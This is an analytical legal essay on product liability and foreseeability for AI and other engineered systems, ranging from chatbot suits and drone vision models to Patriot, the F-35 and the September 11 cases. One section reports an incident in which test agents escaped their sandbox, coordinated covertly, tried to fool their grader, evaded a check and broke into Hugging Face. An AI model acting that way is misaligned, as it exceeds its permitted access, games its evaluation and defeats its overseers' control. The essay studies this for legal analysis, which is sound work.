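Developers still dispute that product liability law applies to chatbots. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google has argued a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI, in suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, contends that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company isn't liable for a criminal's use of factual information. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families in San Francisco who are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

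The distinction between an app's design and the ideas in it is easy to apply to an age check but harder to apply to the way a chatbot talks. If a developer trains a model to be warm and agreeable, and the model then agrees with a user's delusion, its reply is both an expression and the result of a design choice. A company that supplies vision models for drones would have less use for a defence based on expression, because a drone's flight path is not an idea.

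Even if courts hold that their software is not a product, developers can still face claims over its design, because people can also sue for negligence. *Larsen* was a negligence case. A California state court held that social media platforms are not products but let young users' negligence claims proceed. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features in March 2026, and argues that the state should also treat such features as products. The European Union has avoided the problem by listing software as a product in its new Product Liability Directive. The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan makes a case for relying on negligence.

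### Finding a safer design for a trained model

Where the law requires an alternative design, the claimant has to say what the developer should have built instead. Larsen could point to other cars whose steering shafts moved back much less. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that nobody can trace a large language model's harmful output to a particular piece of programming and propose a replacement. *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (Law360, 2026), written by defence lawyers, lists feasible alternative design among the traditional principles that still limit claims against chatbot companies.

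The easiest solution is to propose a change to the system around the model rather than to the model itself. Most of the defects alleged in *Garcia* concerned that surrounding system. Nobody needs to understand how the model works to add an age check, a second sensor, a parachute or a rule against flying towards low sun. Engineers can price and test such features much as they would for a car.

A claimant can also propose a different way of making the model. For example, the developer could have trained it on more pictures taken in low sun, or set the drone to stop whenever the model was less than 99% sure that its path was clear. To show that the alternative would have worked, the claimant's experts can train a second version, run both through the same simulated flights, and count the collisions. They do not need to find the faulty part of the network. The flights should include glare, fog,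 rain and ordinary daylight, because retraining can improve a model in one setting and make it worse in another.

This kind of test measures averages, but the court has to decide about one accident. The experts could recreate the scene and slightly vary the sun's angle and the drone's approach. Suppose the version on sale hit the cable in 40 runs out of 100. If the retrained version hit it in only 3, better training would probably have prevented the accident. If the retrained version hit it in 35, better training probably would not have prevented it.

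Cost and access are bigger obstacles. A claimant might afford to retrain a small vision model but not one of the largest language models, and an outsider has neither the training data nor the model's internal settings. The developer has both and has probably compared many versions before choosing which to release. A claimant's best evidence may therefore be the developer's records, especially if they show that it rejected a safer version to save money or meet a launch date. California's rule that the maker has to justify its design also helps with this imbalance.

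In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) suggest another source of evidence. Courts would examine how a system pursues goals, what it predicts and what safeguards it has, and would use the safeguards as a proxy for the care its makers took. This could help show carelessness when retraining is impractical. It would not by itself show that a safer model was possible, or that such a model would have detected the cable. If no model the experts could build would have detected it, the pedestrian would have to argue that the developer should have added another sensor or should not have let the drone fly there in that light.

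## Conditions and behaviour that nobody anticipated

Developers often say that nobody could have anticipated a failure, especially when there is no careless operator to point to. That can mean three different things:

- **The danger was unknowable.** Nobody could have discovered it with the knowledge available at the time.
- **The developer was unaware of it.** Other people knew, or an ordinary test would have revealed it, but the developer had not found out.
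- **The developer discounted it.** The developer knew about the danger but thought it too unlikely to matter.

In the glare case, the developer might truthfully say that it did not expect sunlight off a glass building to blind the drone's camera. If no engineer anywhere had reason to suspect this, the developer has a good excuse. If a rival had published test results showing the problem, the developer has to explain why it never read them or ran similar tests. If an engineer had raised the problem and a manager had replied that it would hardly ever happen, the excuse depends on whether the manager had grounds for saying so. A company can reasonably discount a danger, since it cannot guard against every remote possibility, but it has to estimate how remote the danger is.

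### How much a developer has to foresee

Courts usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. The leading British example is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a canvas tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the paraffin vaporised and exploded, burning him badly. The House of Lords found for the boy because anyone could foresee that a child might burn himself on a paraffin lamp, even though the explosion was a freak event.

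A year later the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*. An asbestos and cement cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals at a factory. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a worker nearby. Nobody knew at the time that such heat would make the cover react. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but the judges treated an eruption as a different kind of accident and rejected the claim.

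The two decisions are hard to reconcile, because both victims suffered burns from something that was obviously hot. The result depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the harm. The drone's developer will describe the glare accident narrowly, as a reflection from one building at one angle on one afternoon. The injured pedestrian will say that a camera failed in difficult light and the drone hit something. Her description seems closer to how engineers make decisions, because nobody chooses a sensor with one particular building in mind. But under a description as broad as "the drone malfunctioned", every accident would be foreseeable and the test would exclude nothing.

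### The development-risk defence

Product liability does not normally depend on carelessness, so a producer cannot avoid it by showing that it acted reasonably. Under the European Union's 1985 product liability directive, however, a producer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence, or sometimes the "state of the art" defence. The producer has to prove it. Member states could choose to leave it out, and Finland and Luxembourg did.

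The defence is narrow. In 1997 the European Court of Justice held that producers are judged against the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what is usual in the industry. An adviser to the court gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local journal in Manchuria, which a European producer could not be expected to find. The defence would therefore not protect a developer that had not tested for glare if researchers elsewhere had published on the problem.

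An English judge interpreted the defence even more strictly in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge held that the defence did not apply, because it covers only unknown risks and this one was known.

This reasoning could be very bad for AI developers, because everyone in the field knows that trained models sometimes fail on unfamiliar inputs, even though nobody can list those inputs in advance. If knowing about this general tendency is enough to defeat the defence, it will almost never protect the maker of a vision model. Developers could answer that the "defect" is the particular weakness that caused the accident, and that the broader reading makes the defence practically useless for software. The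 new EU directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, keeps the defence and lists software as a product, so its drafters presumably expected software makers to use it sometimes. The directive also takes account of what became discoverable while the product remained under the manufacturer's control, so a developer that keeps updating its drones cannot rely only on what people knew when it sold them.

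American law mostly reaches a similar result in a different way, because the American Law Institute's tests for design and warning defects cover only foreseeable risks. New Jersey's Supreme Court adopted a stricter rule in 1982, refusing to let asbestos companies argue that the danger had been undiscoverable. It reasoned that the companies had profited from the product and could spread the cost of injuries. Two years later, in a case about a drug that discoloured children's teeth, the court limited the asbestos ruling to the circumstances of that case.

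### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery guarding the air base there did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, traces the failure to a rounding error.

Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, the software had to convert that count into seconds, which meant multiplying by one tenth. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals. The computer could store only 24 bits and dropped the rest, which made each tick too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for over 100 hours, so the error had built up:

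- Ticks in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
- Accumulated error: 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO calculated that a timing error of a third of a second shifted the "range gate", the patch of sky where the radar looked for the Scud, by 687 metres. That figure implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the speed GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, 3,750 miles per hour, the shift would be about 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because the system would already have lost its target at a shift of about 137 metres, which it reached after 20 hours.

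In 1992, the numerical analyst Robert Skeel explained why the errors from Patriot's slightly slow clock did not cancel out in its predictions. They should have done so if every measurement was wrong by the same amount. But programmers adapting the system to faster targets had added a more accurate time conversion in only some of the places that needed it, so the software was comparing an accurate time with an inaccurate one.

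The original rounding was defensible. Patriot's designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft in Europe, flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to move after a few hours to avoid detection. After four hours the clock error is about 0.014 seconds, in which an aircraft at that speed covers only about nine metres. The danger came from using the system against much faster targets, and for days at a time, without checking whether the old assumptions still held.

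The danger could have been known before the attack. Israeli crews had recorded their Patriots' performance, and on 11 February the US Army's Patriot Project Office received their data, which showed that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. Since the error grows steadily with time, it would reach that limit after 20 hours (8 × 50 ÷ 20). Nobody at the project office did the calculation. American commanders also had data recorders, but had decided not to use them in case the recorders shut the system down.

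Officials responded to the Israeli data by releasing corrected software on 16 February and, on 21 February, warning crews that "very long run times" could throw off the system's aim. They did not say how long was too long, because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. They also could have told crews that turning the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would fix the problem by resetting the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

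So the officials discounted a danger they knew about because of a guess about users, which they could have checked by asking them. It is less clear who should answer for that. Raytheon had designed the software, as *Machine Failing* notes, but the Army's own office managed the wartime changes and wrote the vague warning. The GAO report never mentions Raytheon. It is also uncertain whether an accurate clock would have saved the soldiers. In a separate review the same year, GAO found strong evidence of a destroyed Scud warhead in only about 9% of Patriot's engagements.

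### The F-35 at Eielson

The Dhahran software failed because users ran it longer than its designers had expected. An F-35 fighter crashed at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska on 28 January 2025 after several problems occurred at once, and its maker had already written about one of them.

According to the Air Force's accident report, the nose wheel would not retract properly after take-off, and when the pilot lowered it again it jammed at an angle. He worked through his checklists and then spent about 50 minutes circling near the base, on a conference call that included five engineers from Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer. He tried two "touch-and-go" landings, briefly touching the runway and taking off again, to try to knock the wheel straight. After the second, the main landing gear did not fully extend. Sensors on the gear indicated that the aircraft was on the ground, so its computers switched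 to the controls for taxiing. The pilot could no longer fly it, and he ejected, suffering minor injuries.

"Cold weather" is a tempting summary, but it leaves out most of what went wrong:

| Factor | What happened | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | The temperature was about −18°C | Nobody, though this is normal for Alaska in January |
| Contaminated fluid | About a third of the hydraulic fluid in the affected landing gear was water, which froze | Air Force maintainers and the people who oversaw the fluid's storage |
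| Sensor logic | Frozen struts could not extend, so the computers treated a flying aircraft as a parked one | Lockheed Martin and the Pentagon office that buys the F-35 |
| The call | The participants settled on a second touch-and-go | The engineers, the pilot and his supervisors |
| Earlier guidance | A Lockheed Martin newsletter of April 2024 had warned that the sensors could cause control problems in extreme cold | Anyone on the call who had remembered it or looked it up |

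The investigators named the ice as the main cause and listed the decisions made during the call, the poor oversight of hazardous materials and the failure to follow servicing procedures as contributing factors. Lockheed Martin can fairly say that it did not put water in the fluid, and that its maintenance instructions would have prevented the accident if the Air Force had followed them.

The newsletter makes it much harder for the company to call the sensor problem unforeseen. The investigators thought that if the people on the call had consulted it, they would probably have recommended a full-stop landing or a controlled ejection instead of a second touch-and-go. The engineers may have missed it because it was written for maintainers and they were focused on straightening a wheel, not on what the flight computers would do next. But a company's knowledge is not much use if its own experts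 don't think of it in an emergency. Courts generally treat what employees learn at work as the company's knowledge, so Lockheed Martin could not easily claim it was unaware of the danger just because these five engineers were.

Whether the sensor logic was a faulty design is a separate question. Contaminated fluid was only one possible cause of a false "on the ground" signal, and a safeguard against such signals would help whatever the cause. The computers could have checked the landing-gear sensors against the aircraft's height, for example. But making it harder to switch to ground controls can also cause accidents. When an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in wind and rain in 1993, its computers took several seconds to detect that it was on the ground. This delayed the braking, the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. Before calling the F-35's logic defective, an engineer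 would have to show that a different rule would have prevented more accidents than it caused.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The Patriot missile system's programmers could have found their error with a calculator. A trained model is harder to check because no line of its code contains the rule that fails.

During training, software adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce its average error on a large collection of examples. The developer then tests the model on examples it was not trained on, usually from the same collection. A good result shows that the model will probably do well on similar examples. It is very weak evidence that the model will do well on different kinds of examples, because training did not reward the model for getting those right.

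A model can also score well for the wrong reason. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospital systems. The network often did worse on X-rays from hospitals it had not trained on. They found that a network could identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly, and that pneumonia was far more common at one system than at another. Recognising the hospital system therefore helped predict pneumonia in training, but was useless or misleading elsewhere.

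Rare scenes can account for a large share of accidents without affecting the test results. Let *u* be the share of scenes that are unlike the training data, *a* the model's error rate on familiar scenes and *b* its error rate on unfamiliar ones. The overall error rate is

(1 − *u*) × *a* + *u* × *b*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drone's vision model makes an error in 0.1% of familiar scenes and 20% of unfamiliar ones, and that one scene in 200 is unfamiliar. The overall error rate is then about 0.2%. If the developer tested only familiar scenes, it would measure 0.1% and expect half the errors that actually occur. If the delivery company then moves the drones to a district full of glass towers, where one scene in 20 is unfamiliar, the error rate rises to about 1.1%, eleven times what the developer measured, even though nobody has changed the software.

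The developer in this example could have predicted the increase, though not which reflection would cause an accident. It knew which pictures it had trained on, and it could have asked customers where they planned to fly and collected pictures in the new district before allowing flights there. Not knowing about the particular reflection is therefore a weak excuse.

Programming the drone to stop when the model's confidence is low helps only if confidence drops in unfamiliar scenes, and often it does not. Many classifiers calculate confidence from the gap between their internal scores for each option. With two options, such as "cable" and "clear", a gap of 1 becomes 73% confidence and a gap of 5 becomes over 99%. In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that, for a very common type of network, moving an input further and further from the training data almost always makes the gap grow without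 limit, so the model approaches complete confidence in an answer it has no basis for. The proof shows that high confidence is not evidence that a scene is familiar. It does not show that the drone will be overconfident in glare, because pixel brightness is limited and real photographs therefore cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data.

### Operating limits

A developer that cannot make its system work everywhere can limit where and when people use it. Engineers who build self-driving vehicles call the permitted conditions the "operational design domain". For the delivery drone, this might include a maximum wind speed, a minimum height of the sun above the horizon and a list of approved districts.

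Such limits can strengthen a developer's defence, since the developer can say it never offered the system for the conditions in which the failure occurred. But stating a limit in the manual does not stop drivers from using the system outside it. In March 2019 Jeremy Banner died in Delray Beach, Florida, when his Tesla drove under a lorry that was crossing the road while Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering. The manual said the steering function was meant for motorways without cross traffic, but the car let him use it on a road with cross traffic. The NTSB listed Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot to suitable conditions among the factors that contributed to the crash. Tesla argued that such limits do not apply to a system that only assists the driver, because the driver decides where it is safe to use.

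Tesla's argument has some force where the driver can easily see that a road is unsuitable, but it is weaker where the system has relevant information that the driver may lack. A car's software can use a map to identify the type of road. Patriot's designers had assumed short runs, but nothing prevented a crew from leaving it on for 100 hours. It could have displayed how long it had been running and a prompt to restart it. Restarting would have taken about a minute.

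How well a limit works also depends on what the system can measure. The drone can work out the sun's position from the time and its own location, so a rule against flying towards low sun is easy to enforce. Reflections are harder to predict because they depend on each building's shape and glass, though the developer could exclude streets where test flights had gone badly. No instrument directly measures whether a scene is unlike the training data. Detectors designed to estimate this miss some unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flag some ordinary ones. A second sensor of a different kind, such as radar, may be more useful because glare is unlikely to blind both sensors.

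The developer must also decide what happens when a drone crosses a limit in mid-air. A drone on the ground can simply refuse to take off, but switching off over a crowded street would be worse than carrying on. Each limit therefore needs a safe fallback, such as climbing above the cables or landing on a nearby roof, and the developer must test that too.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI companies also set operating limits for models they are still testing. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it ran them as agents that could use tools and take many steps on their own. The agents were supposed to stay in a "sandbox", an environment without open access to the internet. They got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke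 into Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and datasets. The unexpected element was the agents' own behaviour, since no outsider had attacked OpenAI and no employee had told them to do it.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the agents' activity for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and began looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, not to steal answers. Logs of their reasoning show that they recognised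 the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. They put much of their effort into evading a check on their methods that OpenAI had never switched on.

Wijk and colleagues had considerable access, including about 1,300 transcripts, but only six days at OpenAI's offices. They relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the material. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they mark it. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions that matter most for foreseeability, such as how the behaviour arose in training and whether the safeguards were adequate.

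OpenAI's own account covers some of that ground. According to a technical report by OpenAI, similar conduct began about two months before the attack:

- **8 May.** An agent without internet access tried to break into the software store to get it.
- **13 May.** Agents began finding one another's notes in the store and using them as a message board.
- **26 May.** Agents used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access.
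- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They decided that the run did not need to stop.
- **5 July.** Staff found that somebody or something had taken over the store at administrator level. They took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they had found.
- **7 July.** The cybersecurity tests resumed. The next day agents found another way to pass messages, and soon afterwards another way out.

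The report says the significance of the message board was not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. This is a claim that they were unaware, and the case resembles that of the newsletter at Eielson, because some people in the company had the information and others made the decision. By contrast, the staff who let the run continue on 27 June seem to have seen a danger and discounted it. OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

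Training may also have encouraged this behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes one training run in which agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken. They sometimes received a reward after using these unintended methods, which makes a model more likely to use them again. One agent exploited a flaw to reach a program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and got full credit.

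The scale of the incident was arguably its least foreseeable feature. Few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would divide up the work, appoint coordinators and persuade one another to sacrifice their own tasks for the group. But by analogy with *Hughes*, a court could ask only whether OpenAI should have foreseen that an agent might escape and break into another company's computers. OpenAI was testing whether its models could discover unknown flaws in software, and it relied on software to keep them in the sandbox. It also knew by early July that agents had found such flaws in that software at least twice.

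### The lawsuits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He argued that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times but publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*).

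The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The state is not suing for negligence, but what OpenAI knew could matter at least as much as it would in a negligence case. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a public-nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes, stressing that they had known of the hazard.

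OpenAI replied that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the leading AI companies have recognised, and pointed to its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint about fairness is reasonable. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, and The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of similar incidents across the major companies. But the argument could weaken OpenAI's defence, because the more common such conduct is, the harder it is to call unforeseeable. Anthropic and Meta made their disclosures only after the attack, so these do not show what OpenAI could have learned from its rivals beforehand. OpenAI's own records from May and June are better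 evidence of what it could have foreseen.

In a separate suit in a California state court, a public-interest law nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, reports that Alabama's attorney general has issued a subpoena and that a coalition of 15 states has demanded more information. Both lawsuits are at an early stage, so the claims about what OpenAI knew remain allegations except where its own report confirms them.

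### Whether a system's own conduct is an outside cause

The agents made plans and hid some of what they were doing, but they were not an outside cause in the same way as a third party. A burglar's decisions interrupt a locksmith's responsibility partly because the burglar can be sued or imprisoned, and nobody can sue or imprison an AI system. OpenAI was also the developer, deployer and operator, since it had trained these agents, chosen their tasks, removed some of their safeguards and supplied their computers.

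Matthias made the best opposing argument when he wrote about learning machines, that nobody can fairly answer for behaviour that nobody could predict or control. This argument is strongest when the behaviour is new. The common law traditionally made a similar allowance for animals. A dog's keeper was not strictly liable for its first unexpected bite, but once she knew the dog was dangerous, she was strictly liable however carefully she guarded it. Courts don't have to treat AI agents like dogs, and a company has far more influence over the character of a model it builds than someone who adopts a dog has over the dog's. Even under this fairly generous rule, OpenAI would have had its warning in May.

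Treating a system's conduct as an outside cause would also reward developers for understanding or restraining their models less, because more of the models' behaviour would then count as somebody else's doing. California's AB 316 already prohibits one version of this excuse. It is fairer to treat the conduct as the way the developer's choices caused the harm, and then ask whether those choices were faulty. A developer could still be blameless under this approach. If OpenAI had contained its agents by every method experts recommended, stopped the tests at the first sign of trouble and still suffered a break-in, it would have caused the harm without being at fault.

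Three outside factors probably contributed to the Hugging Face incident. The software store came from another company and contained flaws that its maker did not know about, people had left passwords and access keys exposed on the internet, and the benchmark unintentionally included impossible tasks. OpenAI could reasonably ask a court to take these into account. But exposed keys and undiscovered flaws are common on the internet, and a program trained to break into computers will look for them.

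## Deliberate acts by third parties

Courts excuse companies more readily when an outsider causes harm deliberately. A bomber or a gunman, unlike an AI agent, can be held responsible for his own crime. But companies whose products are used in a crime are not always excused. American courts rejected claims against fertiliser makers after one terrorist attack, but allowed claims against Boeing to proceed after another. Survivors of a school shooting in Canada now want OpenAI held responsible for how it handled a user whose messages its staff had allegedly flagged as dangerous.

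### When a later act ends an earlier party's responsibility

An intervening cause is anything that happens after a defendant's act and helps to bring about the harm. Most intervening causes do not excuse the defendant. If the drone's developer sells it with a weak rotor and the delivery company then overloads it, the overloading is an intervening cause, but it does not excuse the developer, who should expect some customers to overload their drones. A superseding cause is an intervening cause that ends the defendant's responsibility because it is so extraordinary, or so remote from the defendant's carelessness, that a court thinks it unfair to connect the two.

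Deliberate crimes usually count as superseding causes. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought this matched ordinary thinking, since people tend to trace harm back no further than the last free and deliberate act. New York's highest court gave more practical reasons in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), when it held that gunmakers owed shooting victims no duty to market and distribute guns more carefully. It worried that liability for other people's conduct could be almost limitless and thought such liability unfair.

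However, a crime does not excuse a defendant whose duty was to guard against that very crime. Otherwise, a watchman who slept through a burglary could avoid liability by blaming the burglar. In a 1982 case, a New York police officer shot his wife, and she sued the city for failing to identify officers unfit to carry guns. The city blamed the officer's crime, but a federal appeals court held that the shooting was exactly what the city should have foreseen. An American soldier injured in the Bagram bombing made a similar argument against the bomber's employer in *Hencely v. Fluor*.

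The exception applies only if the defendant should have expected such an act. In a 1963 Virginia case, a six-year-old boy threw a railway switch while a long freight train stood across it, and several cars derailed when the train moved off. The state's Supreme Court excused the railroad because nobody had tampered with that switch before and the company could not reasonably post staff at nearly every switch it owned.

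### Fertiliser and the 1993 World Trade Center bombing

On 26 February 1993 terrorists set off a bomb in the garage under the World Trade Center, killing six people. They had made it from ammonium nitrate, urea and nitric acid. The building's owner, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, sued three companies that it said had made or sold the ammonium nitrate and urea as fertiliser. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian Corp.* (1999), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the suit.

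The case never reached a trial, so the judges had to assume the Port Authority's allegations were true, some of which were damaging to the manufacturers. In 1968 Samuel Porter had patented a way to stop ammonium nitrate fertiliser from exploding by adding 5 to 10% of another fertiliser, at little extra cost. One stated purpose was to deter bombers. Anyone had been free to use the method since 1985. Protesters had bombed a University of Wisconsin building with ammonium nitrate, and Peru had banned sales of both fertilisers after guerrillas used them in explosives. Several American states had considered bills requiring additives, but manufacturers resisted the bills, and none passed.

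The judges still found that the companies owed the Port Authority no duty. The pellets could not explode by themselves, and the bombers had made them dangerous by mixing in other chemicals. Under New York law, a manufacturer is not liable for a danger that someone else creates by substantially altering its product, even if the alteration was foreseeable. The judges cited a case in which a person died after swallowing Tylenol capsules that a criminal had laced with cyanide. The maker had no duty to sell a form of the drug that was harder to tamper with, even though someone had poisoned the capsules the same way four years earlier.

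New Jersey law is more generous to victims, because a manufacturer there can be liable for alterations to its product that its industry could reasonably have anticipated. But the judges thought that one accidental explosion, one American bombing almost 30 years earlier and scattered attacks abroad showed only that the World Trade Center bombing was "a remote or theoretical possibility".

The judges also ruled that the terrorists' acts were a superseding cause. The Port Authority had argued that the fertiliser's makers should have warned dealers to check why customers wanted it. The judges found no such duty and doubted that a warning would have stopped such determined bombers.

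The trial judge had said at a hearing that he couldn't believe a jury would refuse compensation on these facts. The Third Circuit replied that this was only a guess about jurors, and that judges decide whether a duty exists. A company can therefore avoid liability even if a jury would probably have found against it.

Judge William Hoeveler agreed with the result but warned that it rested largely on "a slender and temporal reed", namely that the crime was unforeseeable. He thought courts might recognise new duties as attacks accumulated and manufacturers kept ignoring available safeguards. He was right about the New Jersey half of the decision, but more bombings would not weaken the New York rule on altered products, because it does not depend on foreseeability.

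### Boeing's cockpit doors

On 11 September 2001, hijackers broke into the cockpits of two Boeing 757s. One aircraft crashed into the Pentagon and the other into a field in Pennsylvania. Injured people and bereaved families sued Boeing, alleging that its cockpit doors were too easy to force open. In *In re September 11 Litigation* (2003), Judge Alvin Hellerstein of the federal district court in Manhattan refused to dismiss most of their claims.

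Boeing argued that it could not have foreseen the attacks because no one had ever combined a hijacking with a suicide attack. Hellerstein answered that, under Virginia law, Boeing needed only to foresee that a carelessly designed door would probably lead to some injury. There had been many hijackings, and an aircraft may well crash if strangers take over its cockpit.

Boeing also pointed out that federal rules had not required an impenetrable door. Its only evidence was a policy statement the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had issued in 2002, after the attacks, and Hellerstein did not think that was enough to end the case. Finally, Boeing argued that terrorists were not the door's intended users. Hellerstein replied that the intended user of a locked door is the person who wants it to stay shut. If a burglar counted as the user, no lock maker could be liable for a break-in.

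Hellerstein did not find that the doors were defective. He dismissed the strict liability claims over the Pentagon crash because Virginia does not allow such claims for products. He also accepted that Boeing might later prove it had been reasonable to design the doors for privacy, which the FAA described as their main purpose. Stronger doors also create dangers. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot used a reinforced door to lock out his captain and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The September 11 death and injury suits eventually settled, so no jury weighed these considerations for the 757.

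### What separates the two decisions

The courts reached different results partly because of what the criminals did to the products. The bombers changed the fertiliser's chemistry, whereas the hijackers forced doors that were just as Boeing had delivered them. The difference doesn't come from better evidence on one side, because both courts assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

Foreseeability explains these rulings less well than the judges suggested. Bombers had used fertiliser on several continents, but nobody had deliberately flown a hijacked airliner into a building. The answer depended on how broadly each court described the event, as in the British cases about burns. The Third Circuit asked whether the makers could have expected an attack like the World Trade Center bombing, while Hellerstein asked whether Boeing could have expected hijackers to enter a cockpit and an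 aircraft to crash. If the Third Circuit had asked only whether someone might turn the fertiliser into a bomb, it would have had trouble calling the danger remote.

The cases are easier to distinguish by the function of the part. A cockpit door is arguably meant to keep strangers out, so a locked door that lets them in has failed. Fertiliser that feeds crops works as intended, even if a terrorist could also use it. Hellerstein also stressed that airlines controlled who boarded, while fertiliser makers could not control their customers. That helps explain why he allowed claims against the airlines. But Boeing had no more control over passengers than fertiliser makers have over farmers, so the claim against it depended on the door's purpose.

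Even the airlines' duty to people on the ground was open to question. New York courts had been cautious about holding anyone liable for other people's crimes, and Anthony Sebok (2003) asked in *Judge Hellerstein's Ruling on the September 11 Suits* whether the judge had read the state's law correctly.

Another suit over the 1993 bombing, in which victims sued the Port Authority for failing to secure the garage, fits the same pattern. *New York court hears appeal on liability* (2011), from the legal news service JURIST, reports that a jury put 68% of the fault on the Port Authority and 32% on the terrorists. Jurors evidently thought that someone responsible for keeping bombers out could be more at fault than the bombers. New York's highest court later found the Port Authority not liable, according to JURIST's *New York court* (2011), but it relied on governmental immunity, which a private developer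 would not normally have.

If liability depends on what a product is meant to do, a company that fits a poor safety feature might be liable for it, while a company that fits none could argue that its product was never meant to stop criminals. The fertiliser makers benefited from this when they left out Porter's additive. Courts can reduce this problem by asking whether a reasonable maker would have included the feature, as they do with a second sensor on a drone.

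*Arcadian* would help an AI developer whose model somebody downloaded and retrained to remove its safeguards, because that is a substantial alteration. It would help less when a criminal types questions into a chatbot, because he doesn't alter the product. A chatbot's refusals and threat detection are more like the cockpit door than the fertiliser, because they exist to stop dangerous users.

### The UK Taskforce on bad actors

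English law starts from a similar position. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement covers only "non-deliberate" harms, but these include cases where a developer's carelessness helps someone else commit a crime. The Taskforce compares such a developer to a knife maker. The developer would usually not be liable unless, as Pinsent Masons reports, the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse.

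The exception for obvious danger resembles an older principle about people who create a source of danger that others exploit. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, another law firm's commentary, the Taskforce applied this principle to a developer who releases a model without suitable safeguards, knowing that misuse could cause certain kinds of harm. The Taskforce thought liability in such a case "not impossible" but likely to be rare.

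The exception for preventable misuse depends on what the developer could still do. A company that runs its model on its own servers can suspend a user's account, but one that has published the model for anyone to download cannot take it back. The exception is partly circular, though, because it applies only if the developer should have acted, which is usually what the court has to decide.

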